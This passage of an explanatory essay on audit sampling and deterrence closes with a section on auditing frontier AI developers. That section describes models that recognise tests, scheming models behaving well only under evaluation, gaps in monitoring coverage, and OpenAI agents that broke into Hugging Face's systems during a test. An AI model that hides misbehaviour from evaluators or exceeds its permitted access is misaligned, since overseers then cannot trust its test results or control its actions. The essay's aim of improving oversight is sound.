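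A plant's pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch between an auditor's reading and a college's is weak evidence of misreporting. Over many plants, honest differences should cancel out, but under Gujarat's old system the auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the colleges'.

Another method is to plant known faults and count how many the auditor reports. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. Duflo and colleagues considered repeat checks a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution already varies at random. In an organisation with paper records, the board could place false documents in files the auditor is about to examine, without telling the managers or the auditor.

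Planting faults makes it possible to count how many the auditor missed without searching for rare failures. The estimated recognition rate can still be rough. If an auditor reports 12 of 20 planted faults, the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. For the imaginary organisation with 20 failing projects and a sample of 30, that means a detection probability between 42% and 72%.

The planted faults must also be as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange when nobody knows what the undetected failures look like. If they are too easy to spot, the test will overstate the auditor's ability. An auditor who finds a planted fault may also suspect a test and work more carefully than usual, so it helps to spread the faults across several ordinary audits.

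## How findings in a few projects show a failure across the organisation

An auditor who finds failing projects in a sample can estimate how much of the organisation's other work is also failing, but needs different evidence to show that the failures share a cause.

### Systemic, random and anomalous errors

The European Union pays for local projects through its member states, and an audit authority in each country checks a sample of the projects. The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2013) sorts the errors they find into classes, and auditors treat these classes differently when they estimate the error in the rest of the spending.

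- A systemic error has a cause that also affects projects outside the sample, in circumstances the auditor can define, such as every claim that one office approved in a certain year. The auditor identifies the affected group and works out the error in all of it.
- A random error is one that the auditor has no grounds to put in another class. The auditor assumes that similar errors occur at the same rate among the projects outside the sample.
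- An anomalous error is an anomaly in the sense of ISA 530, one that does not represent others. The auditor counts it once, at its actual amount, and leaves it out if the organisation has already corrected it.

Another class is known errors, which auditors find outside the sample by following up an error inside it. If a sampled payment belongs to an illegal contract, for example, the auditor may look up the other payments under that contract.

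The EU's term "systemic error" is narrower than "systemic failure", because the auditor must be able to identify which projects are affected. If a head-office bonus scheme led staff to skip inspections, that would be a systemic failure, but an EU auditor might well class the skipped inspections as random errors because nothing distinguishes the projects where they happened.

The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017) replaced the 2013 version and covers the 2007–2013 and 2014–2020 funding periods. Both versions are advisory. For 2021–2027, the Commission put standardised "off-the-shelf" sampling methods into law in Delegated Regulation 2023/67, with the stated aims of legal clarity and simplification.

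### Projecting the errors in a sample

Suppose the imaginary organisation spends $100 million on its 400 projects and regards wrong spending of more than 2%, or $2 million, as serious. An auditor draws 30 projects at random, finds errors in six and sorts the errors into classes.

| Error in the sample | Amount in the sample | Class | Amount for the whole organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two projects in one department use a spreadsheet that adds travel costs twice | $30,000 | Systemic | $300,000, from a check of all 20 projects in the department |
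| Three projects in other departments have unrelated overcharges of $20,000, $35,000 and $50,000 | $105,000 | Random | $1,425,000, by projection |
| A bank fault paid one invoice twice, and the bank has returned the money | $40,000 | Anomalous | Nothing |
| Total | $175,000 | | $1,725,000 |

The auditor needs to project only the random errors. The sample includes 28 of the 380 projects outside the department with the faulty spreadsheet, and their random errors average $3,750 per project. Multiplying by 380 gives $1,425,000. The estimate for the whole organisation is therefore about 1.7% of spending, under the limit. If the auditor had projected all six errors in the same way, the estimate would have been $2.3 million, over the limit.

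A different 28 projects would have given a different answer, so the auditor also calculates an upper limit:

upper limit = projected error + z × N × (s/√n) × √(1 − n/N)

N is the number of projects the auditor is projecting to (380), n is the number examined (28), and s is the standard deviation of the errors in the sample, which measures how much they vary from project to project. It is about $11,760 here because most projects have no error and a few have large ones. For a limit that the true figure will exceed only 5% of the time, z is 1.645. The part after the plus sign comes to about $1.34 million. Adding it to the projection and the $300,000 of systemic error gives an upper limit of about $3.1 million.

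The best estimate is below $2 million but the upper limit is above it, so the auditor can neither pass nor fail the organisation. The Commission's guidance has a section on additional sampling for such inconclusive results. More sampling would be expensive here, because if further projects showed the same pattern of errors, the auditor would have to examine about 250 of the 380 projects to bring the upper limit under $2 million. The upper limit is also rough, because the formula works poorly when a sample contains only three errors.

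With money-weighted selection, an auditor can calculate an upper limit on total error even without finding one. By the rule of three, the limit at 95% confidence after n clean draws is about 3/n of total spending. For the organisation's $100 million, the limit is about $10 million after 30 clean draws and $2 million after 150.

### Wrongly dismissing a finding as an anomaly

An organisation has a reason to dispute how its errors are classified. Suppose its managers persuade the auditor that the $50,000 overcharge was also an anomaly, the work of one dishonest employee who has since left, and they repay the money. The projection for the whole organisation then falls from $1.7 million to $1.0 million and the upper limit from $3.1 million to $1.9 million, which changes the audit result from inconclusive to a pass.

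Finding one failing project in the sample is evidence against the managers' account that it is the only one. A random sample of 30 has a 7.5% chance of including the failing project if there is only one, but a 34.5% chance of including exactly one if there are 20. The finding is therefore 4.6 times as likely if 20 projects are failing. An auditor who initially thought one failing project was four times as likely as 20 should now consider the two about equally likely.

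To show that an error is an anomaly, the organisation has to identify its cause and show that the cause could not have operated elsewhere. The bank can do this with a record of every payment its fault affected. If a dishonest employee overcharged a project, that person's departure doesn't show that others were honest. The auditor would at least want to check the other projects that person handled and ask why nobody stopped the overcharge. Even if only one employee was dishonest, the control that should have caught the overcharge probably applies to other projects too.

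### Evidence that failures share a cause

The first sign of a shared cause is usually the same unusual fault in projects that have little else in common. If two projects in different cities, under different managers, both have safety certificates with the same impossible date, the certificates probably came from the same source. Two late reports are weak evidence of a shared cause, because reports are often late for many reasons.

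The auditor then looks for something that connects the failing projects, such as a rule, a software tool, a contractor or a supervisor. A connection is stronger evidence of a common cause when it is rare among the other projects. Suppose both failing projects in a sample used the same inspection contractor. If that contractor works on 50 of the organisation's 400 projects, two unrelated failures would both involve it only about 1.5% of the time. If it works on 320 of them, they would both involve it 64% of the time, so the coincidence is very weak evidence that the contractor is the cause.

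If the contractor is the cause, failures should be common in its projects and rare elsewhere. The auditor can test this by randomly choosing 15 more of its projects and 15 of the organisation's other projects. Suppose six of the contractor's 15 are failing and none of the others are. If the contractor made no difference, all six failures would fall in its group less than 1% of the time. The two original projects don't count in this test because they made the auditor suspect the contractor.

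The extra sample can also show how far the failure extends. Six failing projects out of 15 suggest that about 20 of the contractor's 50 are failing, although the true number could easily be 10 or 30. Finding no failures in 15 projects elsewhere rules out only failure rates above about 18%. The auditor has therefore shown that the contractor's projects are much worse, but not that the other 350 are sound.

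If the suspected cause affects the whole organisation, such as a head-office bonus scheme, the auditor can compare projects from before and after it started, or compare staff it covers with staff it doesn't. If managers skipped few inspections before the bonus and many afterwards, the bonus is a plausible cause. A new manager or a change in the law at about the same time could also explain the increase, so the auditor would have to look for projects that only one of the changes affected.

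Direct evidence can make these comparisons unnecessary. If one project file contains an email in which head office tells all project managers to backdate their inspection records, that file is enough to show a shared cause. The auditor would still need a sample to learn how many managers obeyed.

### Mistaking chance for a pattern

Unrelated failures also cluster by chance. If 20 isolated failures fell at random among the imaginary organisation's 20 departments, on average seven departments would have none, and there would be an 85% chance that at least one department had three or more. A head of department with three failing projects could easily be no worse than the other heads.

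The more features an auditor compares, the more likely it is that two failing projects will share one by chance. Projects have dozens of features to compare, such as region, supplier, manager and start date. Suppose the auditor checks ten unrelated features, each with ten equally common values. Two unrelated projects would match on at least one feature 65% of the time, since the chance of no match is 0.9^10, or 35%. If the auditor reports only the match, it will look as if it had just a 10% chance of happening by coincidence.

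A new sample is the best protection against a chance match, which probably won't recur in projects the auditor had not seen when forming the theory. Auditors should also record which explanations they tried and dropped, so that readers of the audit report can tell whether the auditor suspected the contractor from the start or tested that theory after nine others had failed.

An auditor who wrongly sees a pattern wastes time and may lead the organisation to dismiss an innocent supervisor or replace a sound tool, while the actual faults, each with its own cause, continue.

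### The European Court of Auditors' yearly estimate

Every year the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, uses the errors in a random sample to estimate the error rate across most of the EU budget. In October 2026 it estimated that 3.8% of the 2025 spending it audited broke the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *The devil in the details*. That is about €5 billion of the €130.8 billion audited. The Court treats error above 2% as material.

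The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure* reported that the Court's estimate for 2024 was 3.6%, with an interval from 2.6% to 4.6%. Even the bottom of that interval is above 2%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the Court's verdict. If the intervals in other years are about as wide, the rise to 3.8% the next year is too small to distinguish from chance, but the fall from 5.6% in 2023 is too large to put down to chance alone.

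Changes in method complicate these comparisons. The European Court of Auditors' *Gada pārskati par ES budžeta izpildi 2025. finanšu gadā* (2026), the Latvian edition of its annual report, notes that a new way of quantifying procurement errors slightly lowered the 2025 estimate. Under the old method, the rise would have been a little larger.

The Court gave an adverse opinion on EU spending for the seventh year in a row because it judged the error to be pervasive as well as material. According to the Latvian report, a considerable part of the spending had a material level of error. The error rate was 6.6% in cohesion funding, which pays for jobs, growth and regional development, and 3.9% in agriculture and the environment. Together these areas make up almost two thirds of the audited spending, so the error is widespread.

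The Court gave a milder, qualified opinion on the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which pays countries for reaching agreed targets and is not part of the 3.8%. It found that 9 of 37 grant payments in 2025, nearly a quarter, broke the rules, according to the Romanian news report *Curtea de Conturi Europeană cere UE să își facă temele* by Calea Europeană. But the Court did not consider the problems pervasive. A payment can break the rules on one target and follow them on the others, so the share of faulty payments is a poor guide to the share of faulty spending.

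Auditors can show from the sample alone that error is pervasive, but they need further analysis to determine whether it has a shared cause. Tony Murphy, president of the European Court of Auditors, attributed the errors in the 2024 EU budget to "persistent weaknesses in oversight and accountability structures". The same kinds of error recur, mainly claims for ineligible costs or projects and breaches of the rules for awarding contracts and grants. This fits his explanation, but the same pattern could arise if people in 27 countries independently misapplied complicated rules. Auditors could test the two explanations by comparing error rates under strong and weak national controls where the funding rules are the same.

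The European Commission, which manages the budget, disputes what the estimate means, saying an error "does not automatically mean fraud or waste", according to The Brussels Times' *Auditors flag 3.8% spending errors as EU budget delivers science, recovery reforms*. This is consistent with the Court's findings, since the Court reported 17 suspected frauds to the EU authorities and does not present its error rate as a measure of fraud.

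The Commission and the Court also disagree about the size of the error. The Commission's estimate for cohesion funding was 2.3% and the Court's was 6.6%, according to Antena 3's *CCE*, another Romanian news report. The Commission says the figures are not directly comparable because the institutions have different mandates. The Court says the Commission's figure is probably too low.

The Commission adds that once it and the member states have corrected errors, the final error rate in programmes that reimburse costs is below 2%. It counts €9 billion of preventive and corrective measures in 2025. These figures help show how much money the EU will lose in the end, but they are weaker evidence that the controls work, because recovering a wrong payment doesn't remove whatever caused it. The European Court of Auditors also doubts that corrections work as they should. It reports that the Commission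 did not take its first financial correction decision on cohesion spending from the 2014–2020 period until September 2025, although member states had made corrections of their own.

### The World Bank's review of health projects in India

The World Bank's *Detailed Implementation Review* (2007) assessed the health work the Bank financed in India by examining only five projects. These aimed to control malaria, control tuberculosis, fight AIDS, improve the regulation of food and drugs, and improve health services in the state of Orissa. The projects ran for various periods between 1997 and the end of 2006, according to a minister's reply to the Parliament of India, and had ended by the time the Bank shared the report with the Indian government on 11 January 2008.

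The minister said the report mentioned deficiencies in procurement, oversight and implementation. Problems at all three stages are harder to blame on one careless buyer, because whoever oversees a project should notice when its purchases go wrong.

If the Bank had drawn the five projects at random and all five were failing, that would be strong evidence that most of its projects were failing. If fewer than 55% of its projects were failing, a random sample of five would contain only failing projects less than 5% of the time. But all five were health projects in India, so they are weak evidence about the Bank's lending in other sectors or countries. They are better evidence about Indian health projects, though the strength of that evidence depends on how the Bank chose them.

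The five projects also differed in ways that could help to locate a shared cause. One belonged to a state's health sector, so a fault common to all five could not come only from the national health ministry. It could come from the Bank's own purchasing rules or supervision, from suppliers who sold to several projects, or from practices common across Indian government. An auditor could test whether suppliers were the cause by comparing bids across the projects, and whether the Bank's supervision was the cause by looking at health projects in India that the Bank did not finance.

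Members of parliament asked the minister about the "irregularities" the World Bank had found and what action the government had taken against "the guilty persons". The minister's reply called the findings "deficiencies". The difference matters for punishment, because a court would need proof of what particular people did. It is less important for deciding whether the failure was systemic, since honest officials who follow a bad purchasing procedure can cause the same fault in many projects. The Bank described the review as a strictly confidential internal document, which made it harder for outsiders to judge the evidence for either word.

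## How organisations respond to the prospect of an audit

The calculations so far assume that the failing projects already exist when the auditor arrives. But managers who expect an audit may decide not to cheat, or may cheat in ways the auditor is less likely to notice. Either response makes a clean audit more likely.

### The inspection game

Game theorists model the prospect of an audit as an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s.

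In a simple version, the manager of a project can cheat or be honest, and the auditor can examine the project or skip it. Neither knows the other's choice beforehand. Suppose the manager gains 1 by cheating. If the auditor examines the project, there is a 60% chance of recognising the cheating, and the penalty is then 10. For the auditor, examining a project costs 1, and undetected cheating does 20 of harm. The table shows the expected payoff for each.

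| | Auditor examines the project | Auditor skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Manager cheats | Manager −5, auditor −9 | Manager +1, auditor −20 |
| Manager is honest | Manager 0, auditor −1 | Manager 0, auditor 0 |

The manager's payoff of −5 is the gain of 1 minus 60% of the penalty. The auditor's payoff of −9 combines the cost of 1 and 40% of the harm.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the auditor always examines the project, the manager does best to be honest. The auditor could then save money by not examining it, but the manager would then do better to cheat, which would give the auditor reason to examine again. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out the standard solution, in which each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching. The auditor examines the project one time in six,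 because at that rate the manager's expected penalty exactly cancels the gain from cheating. The manager cheats one time in twelve, because an examination costs 1 and prevents 12 of harm on average if the manager is cheating, so the auditor breaks even at that rate.

Each player's rate depends only on the other's payoffs. If the penalty doubles to 20, the auditor needs to examine the project only one time in twelve, but the manager still cheats one time in twelve, because the auditor examines less often until cheating breaks even again. The solution assumes perfectly rational players who randomise on purpose, so it poorly predicts how often real managers cheat.

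An auditor's choice of projects should not be predictable. Suppose an organisation has 400 projects and its auditor examines 30 of them each year in a published rotation. The average chance of an audit is 7.5%, but the managers of the other 370 projects know that theirs is zero this year, so no penalty will deter them. If the auditor chose the 30 at random each year, every manager would always have some reason to worry.

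### The audit chance needed to deter cheating

A manager who weighs only costs and benefits will stay honest if:

audit chance × recognition rate × penalty > gain

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) similarly assumes that an inspection can miss a violator. Suppose an inspection catches a violator 60% of the time, and the penalty, including paying back the gain, is 10 times the gain. To deter violations, the chance of an audit then has to exceed 1/(0.6 × 10), or about 17%, which would mean examining 67 of the 400 projects. An auditor who can examine only 30 would need a penalty of more than 22 times the gain.

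The table shows the audit chance at which cheating stops paying.

| Recognition rate | Penalty 5 times the gain | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 60% | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| 30% | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 5% | Impossible | Impossible | 100% |

If an auditor recognises only 5% of the cheating in the projects it examines, as might be typical of quick checks on forged documents, a penalty of 10 times the gain does not deter cheating even if the auditor examines every project. No penalty deters managers whose projects are missing from the audit list, because those projects have no chance of being audited.

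An auditor with only 30 checks a year can deter more cheating by including past projects in each year's sample. If project records stay available for three years and the auditor draws a new sample from all the projects each year, a manager who cheats once could be caught in any of those years. If the chances of detection are independent from year to year, the overall chance rises from 4.5% to 12.9%, which is enough to deter cheating at a penalty of 10.

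The auditor could instead concentrate the checks by announcing that all 30 will come from 170 particular projects, which gives each of those projects a nearly 18% chance of being checked. Managers of the other 230 projects could then cheat safely. Spreading the checks over all 400 projects deters managers on every project, but only those whose gain from cheating is below 0.45.

Managers respond to how likely they think an audit is and how large a penalty they expect, and these estimates may be wrong. Field experiments are therefore a better guide than the formula to how much audits deter.

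### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages in Java to test whether the prospect of an audit deters corruption. Each village was about to build a gravel road with government money, typically about $8,800 per village. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly chose some subdistricts in which every study village learned, before construction began, that auditors would certainly come. He randomised by subdistrict because officials in one village might worry if auditors were visiting the next. Prosecutions were rare, but the auditors read their findings aloud at a public village meeting.

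Olken measured corruption independently of the auditors. After the villages had finished building, his engineers dug ten holes at random places in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. His team also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. Some material is always lost in building, so the team built four short test roads, without any theft, to estimate the normal loss. Nobody told the villages that their roads would be surveyed until the engineers arrived.

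In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. Olken's estimates of the reduction range from about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the statistical method and on whether they include culverts and other small works. The reduction was about the same in villages that auditors visited during construction as in those they visited only afterwards, so it probably came from the threat of an audit and not from corrections the auditors ordered.

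The government's audits cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit at much lower cost, but he did not test intermediate rates.

Raising the audit chance 25-fold reduced missing spending by less than a third, probably because detection and punishment remained uncertain. The auditors reported faults in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as badly kept ledgers or missing receipts, which might embarrass an official but would not prove theft. Penalties seem to have mattered too. Olken estimates that in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years, only about 6% of spending would have been missing.

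Officials' relatives also got more of the work when an audit was certain. In villages that expected auditors, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. On average, 30% of households had such work. Auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who had worked on it, so officials who could no longer safely overstate the amount of rock might have given relatives jobs instead. Officials may also have hired relatives because they work harder, which would help the project pass the audit. Olken found some evidence against this second explanation, such as relatives getting more of the better-paid jobs, but does not regard the question as settled.

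Audits may also weaken other kinds of checking. In a separate part of the experiment, Olken invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and found that this had little effect on total missing spending. A reanalysis, *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), found that encouraging villagers to take part greatly reduced missing spending where there was no audit but had no effect where there was one. Villagers may have left the checking to the auditors. If so, audits deter some theft that villagers would otherwise have prevented.

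### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller, the CGU, began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. For each audit, the CGU sent 10 to 15 auditors for a week or two, published their report online and passed it to the police, prosecutors and courts. On average, a municipality had a 1.3% chance of selection in each lottery. Over a mayor's four-year term, the chance ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state.

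*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities being audited for the first time with others, drawn in the same lotteries, that had been audited before. Because the CGU chose both groups by chance, any difference between them is likely to be an effect of the earlier audit. Auditors found 8% fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited municipalities, but about as much mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork. An audit also raised the chance of a later police operation or conviction by 20%.

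Brazilian mayors could not know their exact chance of being audited, because the federal audit agency (CGU) selected municipalities by lottery and held up to seven lotteries in some years but only one in others. Mayors probably raised their estimate of the risk after an audit of their own municipality, or after hearing about one nearby. Corruption fell by 7.5% for each neighbouring municipality that auditors had visited, but only in places with a local AM radio station. This pattern supports the idea that audits deter corruption by making officials expect more of them.

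Avis and colleagues then used a model of how mayors and voters behave to estimate why corruption fell:

- 72% of the fall came from mayors' fear of legal action and other costs outside elections.
- 28% came from first-term mayors' fear of losing re-election.
- Less than 1% came from voters replacing corrupt mayors with more honest ones.

The last figure is small partly because few mayors in the sample had won re-election after an audit. The split depends on the model's assumptions. Avis and colleagues also compared groups of mayors directly and found broadly consistent results, but with wide margins of error.

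In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied the effect of the same audits on municipal bureaucracies. The improvement they found was limited to managerial practices in highly corrupt municipalities, and it lasted only four years. By contrast, Avis and colleagues found less corruption and no change in mismanagement. The two studies may be measuring different people's conduct, since a mayor who fears prosecution does not necessarily change how municipal staff behave.

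### Moving misconduct to what auditors do not check

The deterrence condition applies separately to each way of cheating. If an auditor checks purchases but not hiring, a manager who would have gained 1 unit from a false invoice might instead gain 0.7 units by hiring a relative, with no risk. The audit would then reduce the manager's gain by 30%, although the auditor would see false invoices disappear.

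In Indonesia, even officials on road projects who expected no audit stole in the way that was harder to check, by claiming more material and labour than they had used. This accounted for almost all the missing money, and the prices they reported were accurate. Anyone can check the price of gravel with a supplier, but measuring how much gravel is in a road requires digging it up.

People who know an auditor's fixed rules can also use them to hide fraud. The World Bank's investigators in Kenya skipped most vouchers for 20,000 shillings or less. If district officials had known this in advance, they could have split a large false payment into several small ones. An auditor can remove most of this opportunity, with little extra work, by checking a few of the small payments at random.

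Avis and colleagues found no similar shifts in Brazil. Embezzlement, rigged purchasing and over-invoicing made up about the same shares of corruption in municipalities that auditors had visited before as in others. Municipalities also did not move spending towards areas with less corruption after an audit. When auditors returned to a municipality and examined the same kinds of spending as before, they found no less corruption than when they examined different kinds. Mayors could not easily predict which programmes auditors would examine, because the CGU varied them over time and drew the projects at random.

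However, auditors produced the count of corrupt acts in Brazil, so it would also fall if some mayors had learned to hide their corruption completely instead of stopping it. Avis and colleagues consider such concealment unlikely but cannot rule it out. Olken's results are more convincing on this point because his engineers could measure missing rock that no auditor had noticed.

Predictable audits may lose their effect over time. Avis and colleagues cite research from Puerto Rico, where audit reports published just before an election initially reduced corruption, but the effect faded in later rounds. They point out that politicians in Brazil could not anticipate their audits.

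### Preparing for an announced visit

A manager who knows when the auditor is coming can write the missing inspection records, tidy the site and tell staff what to say. Suppose two weeks' notice lets managers do this well enough to cut the auditor's chance of recognising a failing project from 60% to 20%. The chance of detecting at least one of 20 failing projects with a sample of 30 then drops from 61% to 26%. If the penalty for cheating is 10 times the gain, the chance of being audited needed to deter it rises from 17% to 50%.

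Advance notice of an audit does less harm when the work has not yet started. The Indonesian villages knew about the audits before they bought any rock, and the obvious way to prepare was to build a better road. If officials had learned of the audits after the road was finished, they could have improved only the paperwork. An auditor can therefore safely announce an audit of planned projects, but should give little notice before examining finished ones.

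Giving notice can be legitimate, because an auditor who arrives unannounced may find the relevant staff away and the files locked up. One compromise is to agree on a date but name the projects only on arrival. The auditor can also rely on evidence that managers cannot alter at short notice, such as the materials in a finished road.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

People who can tell when a check is under way can behave well while it lasts and badly the rest of the time, even without advance notice. The German carmaker Volkswagen built diesel cars that did this automatically. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software that detected the official emissions test.

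In that test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The software detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

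Road tests had revealed the discrepancy more than a year earlier. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure how much diesel cars polluted in normal driving. The engineers fitted portable instruments to three cars, two of them Volkswagens. The Volkswagens passed in the laboratory but emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit on the road. Hills and traffic raise any car's emissions, but the third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within the limit.

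California's air regulator and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. California tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. The EPA then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted what the software did.

The laboratory test could not detect this failure, but testing two cars on the road was enough to raise suspicion because every car of the same model ran the same software. The best defence against this kind of evasion is to measure behaviour under conditions the subject cannot distinguish from ordinary use, and compare it with behaviour under test. This is harder with AI models that recognise tests. The engineering colleges in Gujarat made a similar comparison when they measured factories' pollution again without warning.

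### Announcing audits and hiding the selection

Auditors can deter cheating only if managers expect an audit, but they can detect past cheating more easily when the audit is a surprise. They can reduce this conflict by announcing the chance of an audit without revealing which projects they will examine.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows how an inspector can benefit from publicly committing to a random inspection rate, using a roulette wheel or another device whose odds outsiders can verify. In the game above, the auditor would commit to examining the project slightly more than one time in six. The manager would then have no reason to cheat, and the auditor's expected cost would be about 0.17, compared with 1.67 if neither side commits. Most of the saving comes from preventing the harm of undetected cheating.

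A promise to audit is hard to keep, because once managers are honest, each audit seems a waste of money. An auditor who quietly stops will save money until managers notice. Brazil's public lotteries made it harder for auditors to stop unnoticed. In Indonesia, auditors visited one randomly chosen village in each selected subdistrict early on to show that the threat was real.

Avis and colleagues describe an experiment in which the CGU told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would draw 30 of them for an audit a year later. The announcement raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points, which gave all 120 a reason to behave better, although the CGU had to pay for only 30 audits. The share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

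Publishing the exact audit rate will deter managers more if they underestimate it but reassure them if they overestimate it, so whether to publish depends on what they already believe. Avis and colleagues simulated what would happen if every Brazilian mayor heard about audits in neighbouring municipalities. In the simulation, corruption fell by only 2.4% among first-term mayors and 1.3% among second-term mayors, because the news led some to raise their estimate of the risk and others to lower it.

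An auditor who suspects a past failure should secure the evidence before announcing any audits. In the imaginary organisation, the auditor could first get copies of this year's records from the bank and the main suppliers, then announce that every project will have a one-in-five chance of an audit from next year. Managers who had already cheated could not change those copies, and managers deciding whether to cheat next year would know the odds of an audit.

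## What can be sampled inside a frontier AI developer

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An auditor could treat many things at such a developer as projects, from a months-long training run to a single session in which an employee asks a model to fix some code. Each kind of project has its own audit list, and the developer keeps nearly all of these lists.

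### The projects and their lists

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Staff test some of these and may use a model inside the company long before the public can. Each session with a model can leave a transcript, a record of what someone asked, what the model wrote and what actions it took. Outsiders rarely see the lists in the table, so the last column is partly guesswork.

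| What an auditor could sample | Who keeps the list | Is the list complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | The developer, which schedules the computers | Probably, but the auditor has to check it against total computer use |
| Checkpoints | The developer | Only for versions it saved and kept |
| Internal uses of models | The developer, often team by team | Probably not, because teams can start new uses themselves |
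| Transcripts | The developer's logging systems | Nearly, where logging is switched on |
| Test results | The developer, and outside testers for their own tests | The internal list may be, but the published results are a selection |
| Incident records | The developer | No, because someone has to notice an incident first |
| Safety decisions | Often nobody | No, because staff make them in meetings, messages and conversations |

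A developer has many more models than its public products suggest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list research models, previews for partners, versions adapted to one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. They use the term "portfolio blindness" for examining the most visible model and treating it as representative of the rest. They also warn that auditors may not know about large unannounced training runs or internal uses. They propose that auditors account for the company's computing hardware and how the company uses it, much as an auditor of the imaginary organisation would trace payments to projects. Hardware or usage that auditors can't account for could mean that the company is misleading them or has lost track of its own work.

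Transcripts are probably the closest thing to a complete list that an auditor can sample from. OpenAI runs an automated monitor over the sessions of its internal coding agents, models that write and run code with little supervision. Less than 0.1% of that traffic goes unmonitored, according to IT Brief Australia, mostly in bespoke or local setups. But 0.1% of ten million sessions would be 10,000, and unusual setups may well carry unusual risks, so an auditor should sample the unmonitored sessions separately.

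Published test results are a poor substitute for the full set. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' public reports often leave out how testers worked, and sometimes don't name the outside testers. An auditor could ask for every test the developer ran on a model and compare them with the published ones. An auditor could also review the developer's own assessment of its risks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses dangers from advanced AI, did this for part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, using some non-public material. That part argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. A reviewer who starts from the company's argument is more likely to find a flaw in its reasoning than a danger the company never considered.

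Safety decisions are the hardest to sample because there may be no list of them. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes creating one. Each time a developer changed course during training, its staff would record what they had seen and what they did about it. The developer would then share the log, possibly redacted, with outside reviewers. An auditor could check the log by starting from the test results. If a checkpoint failed a safety test and the log has no decision about it, either nobody acted or the log is incomplete.

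### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Before a release, developers and outside testers usually examine the finished model, or something close to it, so they sample only one stage of its life cycle, often in a hurry. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

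Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, argues that a danger may be visible during training but hidden by the end. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model can pass the final tests only if it judges well when to misbehave and nobody can follow its reasoning. Partway through training, one of these conditions may not yet hold.

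Suppose a developer saves 100 checkpoints, and a fault is visible in 10 consecutive ones before further training hides it. Testing only the last checkpoint would find nothing. Testing every twentieth checkpoint would have a 50% chance of including a faulty one, and testing every tenth would be certain to include one.

The developer's repairs can also make the final tests less informative. When staff see bad behaviour during training, they may fix its cause or train the model on examples of better behaviour. After many rounds of training on such examples, the model may no longer show the bad behaviour even if the cause remains. Apollo Research wants auditors to review these decisions as well as the model, because a developer that keeps training until the tests find no problems has partly trained the model to pass them.

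Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. If a model hid its scheming from the start, earlier tests would miss it too. Nobody has yet found a scheming model of this kind in real use, so auditors have no known case on which to measure how often they would recognise one.

There is firmer evidence that risks can arise from internal use. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before they are released publicly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Pre-release tests of OpenAI's public models would not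 have included that model.

A final test also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can change a released product's risks without changing the model, by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests testing a model repeatedly during its life, for example when it overtakes the best earlier model, when the developer connects it to new tools, or when outside research makes it more capable. Tests during training need not delay a release, since evaluators can run them while training continues.

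### How many transcripts it takes to find a rare behaviour

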